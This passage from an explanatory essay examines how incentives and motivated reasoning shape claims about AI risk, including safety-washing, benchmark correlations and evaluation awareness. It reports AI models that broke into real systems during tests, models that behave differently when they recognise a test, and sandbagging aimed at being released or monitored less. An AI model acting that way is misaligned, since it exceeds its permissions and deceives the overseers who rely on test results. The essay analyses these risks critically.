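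Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher who ignores a warning suffers 5 units of harm from bad decisions. If everyone else faces the warning, they will fix or stop the project, so facing it causes only 2 units of worry, and the researcher faces it too. If everyone else ignores it, the project will go ahead and do great harm, and a researcher who faces the warning lives with 10 units of dread, so ignoring it is easier. The same people with the same evidence can therefore end up as a realistic group or a deluded one, and no one in either group wants to change alone.

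In this model, denial is contagious only when it makes things worse for the other members. When one member's overconfidence helps the rest, for instance by making that person work harder, the others find it easier to face the facts. Denial about a catastrophic technology harms the others, so it is the contagious kind. Bénabou also shows why groups treat dissenters badly. Members would agree in advance that they want honest critics, but once there is bad news, the critic disturbs everyone's peace of mind.

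*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, tested whether people in one industry believed their own reassurances. It traced the homes bought and sold by 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of packaging mortgages into investments, and compared them with those of 400 lawyers and 400 financial analysts who had no professional connection with housing. Managers who knew in 2004–2006 that house prices were about to collapse should have sold their homes, or at least put off buying.

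On average they did neither. Some groups of managers bought more aggressively than the comparison groups and lost their own money when prices fell. This is strong evidence that most of them were sincere, but it does not prove that their jobs had biased them, since many people with no stake in mortgages also expected prices to rise. The managers were already exposed to the losses and saw no danger, so making them share the losses would not have been enough to make them careful.

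Share sales by AI staff could not serve as a similar test, because anyone with $44 million in a single company has good reason to sell some of it, whatever they think about extinction. A useful test would have to measure choices that depend on whether these employees expect a catastrophe, such as how much they save for old age.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

Beliefs can also vary with a person's position in an organisation. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect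 to lose only one.

The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been correct, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

Feynman also described how the managers interpreted warning signs. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case burning a third of the way through. Officials spoke of a safety factor of three, because a seal would fail only if the gas burned all the way through. But the designers had not intended the seals to burn at all, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood the rocket. Yet each safe return made the next launch seem more acceptable.

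He could think of two explanations for the managers' figure, and did not claim to know which was right. The managers might have been exaggerating to protect NASA's funding, or they might have sincerely believed the figure because they had lost touch with their own engineers.

AI companies may show the opposite pattern. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing advanced models, wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees are generally more concerned about extinction, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). This was one employee's impression, not a survey. If accurate, it counts against the simple theory that the people with the most shares worry least. Many of Anthropic's early staff joined because they took the danger seriously, which may explain why they still do.

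### Two warnings from inside Anthropic

Marks was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there and about three years at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also claimed that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. In a public reply, Hubinger agreed with Coxon, estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

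Both men spoke against their own interests. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The value of those shares is not public, and as a recent hire he probably had much less at stake than the average employee. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which his warning could also have harmed. Hubinger kept his job, but he spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. According to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, the remark might complicate the sale.

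Anthropic sold its shares in November for more than it had first proposed. Investors may have thought the danger was remote, or expected to make money before it arrived. The warning seems to have cost Hubinger and his colleagues little. He could not have known that in September, so his remark is still good evidence of what he believed.

Dissent has rewards too. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within two days, and in October he testified before the New York City Council. In November he told a Stanford University audience that his OpenAI shares were "blood money" but that he liked money. After widespread ridicule, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), and he now plans to work for a non-profit. He says the attention surprised him, and it would have been hard to predict.

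Coxon could observe first-hand what his colleagues feared, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed it. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it. He did not claim that the work was fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that racing would force companies to cut corners. His later view that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI is a forecast, which he could not check directly by working at the company. Hubinger added to his own warning that the risk from present models is low.

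Coxon's account suggests that people at an AI company can engage in motivated reasoning and still believe the danger is real. He described Anthropic's staff as fully aware of the stakes but convinced that nobody else would act responsibly, and told Mills that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify continuing. Employees who want to keep working on a dangerous technology can decide that it isn't dangerous, or that it would be more dangerous if anyone else built it. The second belief lets them continue without denying any of the evidence about risk.

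### Bias among those who warn

People who warn about AI can have the same bias. Coxon gave up his shares and left the industry because he thought the danger was grave, so discovering that he had been wrong would be painful. A safety researcher who questions every reassuring test but accepts every alarming one makes the same mistake as the coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment. Bénabou's reasoning also applies to a community organised around a danger, if its members punish anyone who doubts it. Leike disowned a memo in which he had expressed worry, which shows that people can overcome this bias, at least when the new evidence is strong enough.

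Each side can explain the other's beliefs in this way, so the explanations don't show who is right. They can't even explain why Leike and Hubinger, who work for the same company and accept most of the same facts, differ about how hopeful to be.

Evidence could narrow that gap. If models trained for a long time on tasks like running a business stay well behaved, even in situations they cannot recognise as tests, Hubinger's main worry will look much weaker. If they start gathering power and hiding it, Leike's trend from 2025 will have been a poor guide. Researchers don't have to wait for commercial models to provide this evidence. Hubinger proposes that they deliberately build small misaligned models through this kind of training now, while people can still tell when something has gone wrong.

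## How can safety claims make an early all-clear look justified?

An all-clear is easier to believe when a company can point to safety work, even if that work has little to do with the danger. Safety-washing means presenting work, test results or commitments as providing more safety than they do.

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on greenwashing, which Jay Westerveld applied to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment, which also reduced the hotels' laundry costs. At least one person who worked in AI ethics remembers hearing "safety-washing" often in 2018. The term later spread among people worried about AI catastrophe, partly through *Beware safety washing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay's examples include a company that picks whichever approach to safety is convenient, and one that shows off its safety team to the media but gives the team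 little power.

A reader objected that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the word to attack those who prefer a different approach. This is a good reason not to apply it to research that merely seems unpromising. The objection matters less when a company makes a specific claim, because critics can compare the claim with the evidence for it.

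Even in good faith, a developer can make weak evidence seem to support a strong safety claim. It can test for something easier to measure than the danger, publish only the tests that went well, change the threshold after seeing the result, or treat a lack of observed harm as a lack of danger.

### Measuring something easier than the danger

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Some questions give too little information to identify a culprit, so a model that names one is guessing. The others can be answered from the text, so they mostly test reading. The benchmark's designers included these only for comparison, but Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

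Ren and colleagues wanted to know how many safety benchmarks mainly measure general ability. They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. To calculate it, they put the test scores on the same scale, then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most across the models. This sum was the capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

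They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They made the same comparison with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

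| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Handles language problems that fooled older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
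| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with misleading changes to a text | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Copes with stronger changes of the same kind | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resists attack text generated by an algorithm | −28.4% | −9.2% |
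| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not guess from stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP | Resists tricks written by another AI | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −83.0% |
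| WMDP, cyber | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP, biological | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly measures little else. Around half the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked capability. QuALITY and GPQA count as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but a model can score well on either just by being better at answering questions. The BBQ questions that contain their own answers had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

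A measure can also mislead because of how it is calculated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, a penalty that is lower for better forecasts, but this score also rewards accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 95% sure gets a penalty of about 0.05 (0.95 × 0.05), while an equally well calibrated model that is always 60% sure gets 0.24 because it is right less often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

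Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They also conclude that alignment theory, which derives research problems from possible future dangers, is a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their data don't support a claim that broad, because the study measured alignment by how well models pleased users and graders, which has little to do with whether a future system would hide its goals.

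Those models date from early 2024 and are far weaker than today's. A few more recent comparisons are possible using system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports that the model did better than Claude Mythos 5 in an automated audit of its behaviour, although it was not more capable overall, so the audit does not simply measure capability. Opus 5 was also more accurate than its predecessor but made up facts slightly more often, a change that a benchmark tracking accuracy could have missed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that this newer, more capable model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in one set of tests, which the company ran without its usual extra safeguards. This fits the 2024 finding that resistance to misuse does not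 come automatically with capability. But these comparisons involve a handful of models from one company, and confirming or overturning the 2024 correlations would require repeating the analysis on dozens of current models.

### Is a safety gain from greater capability still a gain?

A developer could reply that it doesn't matter why a model became safer. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, its users are safer.

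Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability can improve some safety properties but argue that it can also raise overall risk. A larger model that avoids more misconceptions also tends to know more about making weapons. A company could therefore truthfully publish a rising safety score while the chance of a catastrophe increased. They also argue that if a problem shrinks as models grow, safety researchers should work on problems that don't shrink.

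A ten-point gain on TruthfulQA is also poor evidence for an all-clear. If almost any larger model would make that gain, it is about equally likely whether or not the worst dangers are under control, so a listener learns only that the company has built a larger model. The developer can still fairly claim that the model makes fewer mistakes.

### Publishing only the good results

Suppose a developer tests whether its model refuses to help with weapons. The model refuses 99% of requests in English, 98% in Spanish and 70% in Swahili. The company publishes the English and Spanish results and reports that its model refuses nearly all dangerous requests. Both published figures are correct, but anyone with translation software can ask in Swahili, where the model fails to refuse 30% of requests.

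Some developers publish embarrassing results. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored. A company that wanted only to look safe would have left these out, but readers still can't tell whether Anthropic left out anything worse.

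### Why developers may prefer easy tests

A developer has less to hide if its tests rarely produce bad results. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nine were about safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. For each kind of research, they asked how it would help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

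Passing an evaluation helps a company to claim that its model is safe and may satisfy a regulator, while failing one can harm the company's reputation. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect companies to want to develop the tests themselves, and warn that they might design ones that "appear rigorous but are in fact relatively easy to pass". Hiring an outside firm only partly solves this, because companies may prefer firms with easier tests. A lenient test can benefit a company even when the regulator knows it is lenient.

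Delaney and colleagues are reasoning about incentives, and do not accuse any company of having done this. They note that a company might also design its own tests for good reasons, such as knowing technical details that outsiders don't. But developers also have an incentive to find out what a model can do at its best, because this often means giving it extra training or tools, and they may learn from that how to build better products.

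A low score on a test for a dangerous ability is reassuring, and a developer can make one more likely by giving the model too little time or too few tools. This gets harder as models improve. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be very informative. Anthropic kept its rating of that risk at "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

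### Changing the threshold after the result

Suppose a developer promises to stop training any model that can complete half of a set of research tasks without help. Its new model completes 55%. The company reviews the tasks, decides they were easier than it had thought and raises the threshold to 70%. It may be right about the tasks, but it probably wouldn't have reviewed them if the model had completed 45%. Its thresholds will therefore tend to move in the direction that lets it continue training.

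Developers can make an early all-clear look justified because they write the safety thresholds themselves. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its safety policy at any time, so the policy ultimately depends on trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

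A company can have a good reason to update a threshold, since one written before the technology existed may well be in the wrong place. To judge the update, an outsider would need to know how the latest models scored against both the old and new thresholds, and whether the company had seen those scores when it made the change.

### Treating no observed harm as no danger

In November 2026, SE Gyges was reassured that no big AI incident had followed the one in July. But if such an incident had a one-in-three chance of happening each month, there would still be about a 20% chance of going four months without one. Even three years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a monthly chance above about 8%, and an 8% monthly chance would make a catastrophe more likely than not within a year.

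The lack of a big AI disaster so far counts against anyone who predicted frequent disasters, but that record comes mostly from weaker models than the ones now in use. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising until something happens, and that the record so far only modestly offsets this.

There may also have been harm that nobody noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR, and discovered a fourth incident. One of the company's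 models had broken into a real system in January, and the company had not known about it for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. This search provides much better evidence than the first, although it depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by Claude models. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it uses to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

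### When a model knows it is being tested

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by showing models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

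Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. Its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect, so the company thinks the models may do this more consistently than its researchers believe. Any rate of test recognition that a developer publishes could therefore be too low.

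A clean test result can be very weak evidence of safety if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrustworthy model misbehaves in 30% of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognised none of twenty test scenarios, it would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of behaving well in all of them. If it had a 90% chance of recognising each one, that chance would rise to 54%. A researcher who began 50% sure that the model was trustworthy should then be only about 65% sure after a clean result, even if a trustworthy model would always get one.

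A model can also do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic notes that a person could instruct a model to do this, or the model could choose to do it to get released or be monitored less. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it.

Test awareness does not always hide bad behaviour. The model that Jan Leike's team made less likely to notice tests behaved better. A model may also act worse if it thinks nothing is real. In all four of Anthropic's break-ins, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the real internet. More realistic tests would help with both problems, though a more capable model may be better at spotting the remaining differences from real use.

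### Who rates the risk in a system card?

Few readers finish a system card of nearly 200 pages, so many will rely on its overall rating. Anthropic assigns its own rating and ran most of the tests of Claude Opus 5 in-house, with contributions from outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's rating for misalignment depends on a chain of claims in the August risk report. For instance, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It bases these claims partly on experience with earlier models and alignment test results. The report lists limitations including evaluation awareness and the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

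Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk have become less favourable. The earliest is in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and a later one is in Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
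| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| 14 August 2026 | Models covered by the risk report | Low |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

Because the ratings are words, a reader can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

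A safety rating can depend on an earlier one. In July, Anthropic rated Opus 5 "very low" partly because it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. Six days later, the company disclosed the first three break-ins. One of the models involved was Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) attributes the new rating to greater uncertainty after these disclosures. The company could have defended the old rating, since its risk report conceded that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so announcing the new rating went against its financial interest.

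The change may not have hurt the company much, however, because the incidents were already public and keeping the old rating might have damaged its credibility more. A "low" rating is also still reassuring. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a more powerful internal model but was not slowing development overall. The company was also less cautious elsewhere. It told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not evidence of misaligned goals, then walked this back, according to a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

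Outsiders can check these ratings only as far as the developer allows. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on different terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials, and METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR had only the company's internal report and could not check the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions.

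For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in November, METR had far more access, including to a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Other outsiders can't easily settle the question, because much of the data METR used is still private.

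## Who gains from saying that the danger continues?

A developer's warnings that AI is still dangerous can advertise how powerful its products are, or help bring in rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. Safety organisations raise money from worried people, government agencies get budgets and powers to deal with the danger, and a dissenter may find a large audience. Listeners should judge these warnings as they would an all-clear from someone who gains by giving it, by asking how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false.

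### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how people with very different motives come to support the same rule. Baptists lobbied for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

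Yandle developed the idea after he joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove expensive rules, but some feared he would succeed. A rule can protect an established company from competitors and new technology while voters think its only purpose is to protect the public.

Safety rules for AI could work this way if they cost every developer about the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that audits and security cost $100 million a year. A company with $60 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.2% of it on them, but a start-up with $200 million would spend half. The large company would gain from the rule if it would otherwise lose more than $100 million a year to start-ups, and warnings about AI would help get the rule passed.

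In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that were hurting start-ups. The details of the rules a company supports are a good test of this charge. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it gives Anthropic little protection from start-ups. A ban on releasing models that anyone can download would protect Anthropic much more.

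Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of coalition. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by the economist Susan Dudley, concludes that which public-spirited arguments win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. Under President Trump, the need to beat China has been a winning argument, and it helps companies that want light regulation for their own reasons.

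In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory crude. The theory helps explain why a rule passes, but a bootlegger's profits are not evidence about how much harm alcohol does. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, campaigned to convince Americans that his rivals' alternating current was deadly. He had an obvious commercial motive, but high-voltage wires were killing workers in New York.

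### The March of Dimes

A charity that fights a single danger can lose its purpose when the danger ends. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to defeat polio, and its March of Dimes campaigns collected small donations from tens of millions of Americans. In 1951 Jonas Salk, one of the researchers it funded, began developing a vaccine. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, told a friend that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete".

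O'Connor hired the friend, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about what came next. Glasser commissioned surveys of the public and the charity's volunteers, then drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One was that the problem should threaten people of every class in every region, which suited a charity that depended on small donations. The leaders chose their next danger partly by its ability to attract money and help, and they rejected old age and mental illness partly because they doubted that volunteers or the public would support those causes.

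The foundation's leaders did not prolong the fight against polio. Glasser helped direct the vaccine's field trial in 1954, and the announcement in April 1955 that the vaccine worked cost the foundation a great deal of money. Contributions had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, but by 1958 the foundation's total revenue was $35 million. In 1959 its chapters in half the states were insolvent, and they owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients.

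In July 1958 O'Connor announced a broader mission that included arthritis and birth defects as well as polio. Donations kept falling until 1965, when the charity concentrated on birth defects. They did not return to their 1954 level until the 1980s. The March of Dimes's official history leaves out the fall in donations and the insolvent chapters.

The charity's losses show how strong the incentive to prolong a danger can be, but the charity had funded the research that caused them. It also could not have hidden its success for long, because donors could see polio cases fall from tens of thousands a year to a handful. There is no similar count for AI catastrophe, so a safety organisation could sincerely keep warning long after the acute risk period had ended, and its donors would have no obvious way to tell that it was wrong.

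### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The donors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. By her count they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy had given by far the most.

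There is good evidence that many safety groups depend on the same few people. Staff at a group with one cause and one main donor would find it hard to announce that their work was no longer necessary. A foundation such as Open Philanthropy has less reason to prolong alarm about AI, because it supports many causes and could spend the money on another. It has also funded alignment research at AI companies, which suggests that it isn't trying to turn the public against them.

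The evidence that the money changed public opinion is much weaker. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides their AI charities, including press freedom. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. If the donations had caused the distrust, people would presumably worry more about extinction.

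Adelstein also pointed out that wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. The donors may have given money because they were already worried. And $1 billion over several years is small compared with the money on the other side, since Anthropic alone took in that much every six days in the third quarter of 2026.

### Agencies and dissenters

Yandle came to think that regulators try to minimise trouble for themselves, including the trouble that comes from making mistakes and annoying legislators. Fear of blame therefore gives an agency a reason to say that the danger continues, even if an all-clear would not affect its budget. That reason is stronger because most people who lose out from a needless restriction will never know what they missed. An agency like the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center might also lose its budget after an all-clear.

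Politicians limit how far an agency can go. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, cited by Yandle, found that the Federal Trade Commission's behaviour followed the political make-up of the congressional committees that oversaw it. Under a president who calls AI danger a hoax, officials may help their careers more by staying quiet.

Dissenters can gain too. The newsletter Big Technology lists major podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that lobby against AI, but adds that these rewards don't invalidate the warnings. The rewards are also uncertain, and later dissenters will have to compete with Jacob Coxon for attention.

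### Were the warnings of September 2026 marketing?

Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's reply came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and OpenAI was considering it. Many commentators suspected that talk of extinction was a way to attract investors. The political scientist Ian Bremmer made a moderate version of this argument at GZERO Media, which he founded. He thought AI's risks were real but that the industry's leaders exaggerated them, some deliberately and some without realising it.

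Bremmer gave two ways the companies might gain. Describing a model as all-powerful creates excitement before a share sale, and a slower pace would suit companies that were struggling to finance and build enough data centres.

Richard Seymour argued in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work deserves unprecedented investment. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio accepted that the fear might be sincere but thought it could still work as advertising, because people will assume that an AI able to end civilization can also handle their email.

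Big Technology replied that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". Politicians were already using the warnings to call for hearings and pauses, while the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations. Local opposition to data centres could cost the companies more than any excitement was worth.

This reply is strong against Bremmer's second point. According to Goel, in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, Anthropic must make many of its payments for computing capacity even if demand falls short, so it can't afford to stop growing. A slowdown would help it only if it covered all the leading companies and applied to training new models, because they could then save on research and keep selling their existing models. A pause by Anthropic alone, or a local ban on data centres, would not help it in this way.

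Anthropic probably didn't think that warnings about AI danger would sell shares, because it gave them little space in its pitch to investors. Its website for the share sale opened with faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. Only one of the 11 chapters in its video for investors was about frontier and safety research, and most of the rest covered products, customers and finance. The warning about extinction was in the prospectus, where, as DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out, securities law requires a company to disclose its risks.

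Anthropic's share sale doesn't show whether its warnings about AI attracted investors. By the fourth day of its meetings with investors, the company had orders for about six times as many shares as it was offering, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, so the warnings clearly did not frighten investors away. Outside estimates of the company's value had fallen from as much as $2 trillion before the sale, but shares in other AI companies were falling too.

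It is also unclear how much the warnings added to political opposition. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress, but voters had other reasons to dislike data centres, such as their demand for electricity.

None of this rules out a milder theory from the TechCrunch editor Kirsten Korosec, who suggested that companies may show off their models' abilities without meaning to when they disclose that the models have escaped controls. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents looked too much like real loss of control to be polished publicity. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported both views in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).

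Some actions could be either sincere caution or marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few approved organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column in The Straits Times, compared this with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, which it later released with no result except more curiosity about the company. But Anthropic says the restriction may have cost it revenue. A company that only wanted publicity could have issued the same warning and sold the model to everyone, so the restriction is better evidence of sincerity than the warning.

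### Calling for everyone to slow down

The weekend after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for the United States and China to pace AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, quickly supported him. President Trump rejected the idea because it might cost the United States its lead over China.

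A company gives up very little by supporting a joint slowdown if the slowdown is unlikely to happen. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence that the executives would accept one. Amodei's promise to bring in evaluators whatever his rivals did is stronger evidence, since it exposes Anthropic to criticism from people it doesn't fully control.

An executive can have good reasons to want a joint slowdown and still refuse to stop alone. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that. In the paper's model, if companies can observe one another only imperfectly, each wants to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped.

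*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule might slow AI development. In an illustrative calculation, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, and a common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. Restraint by one company does not slow the others, because they still gain as much from speeding up. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the result explains why a company might sincerely call for a rule that it would not follow alone.

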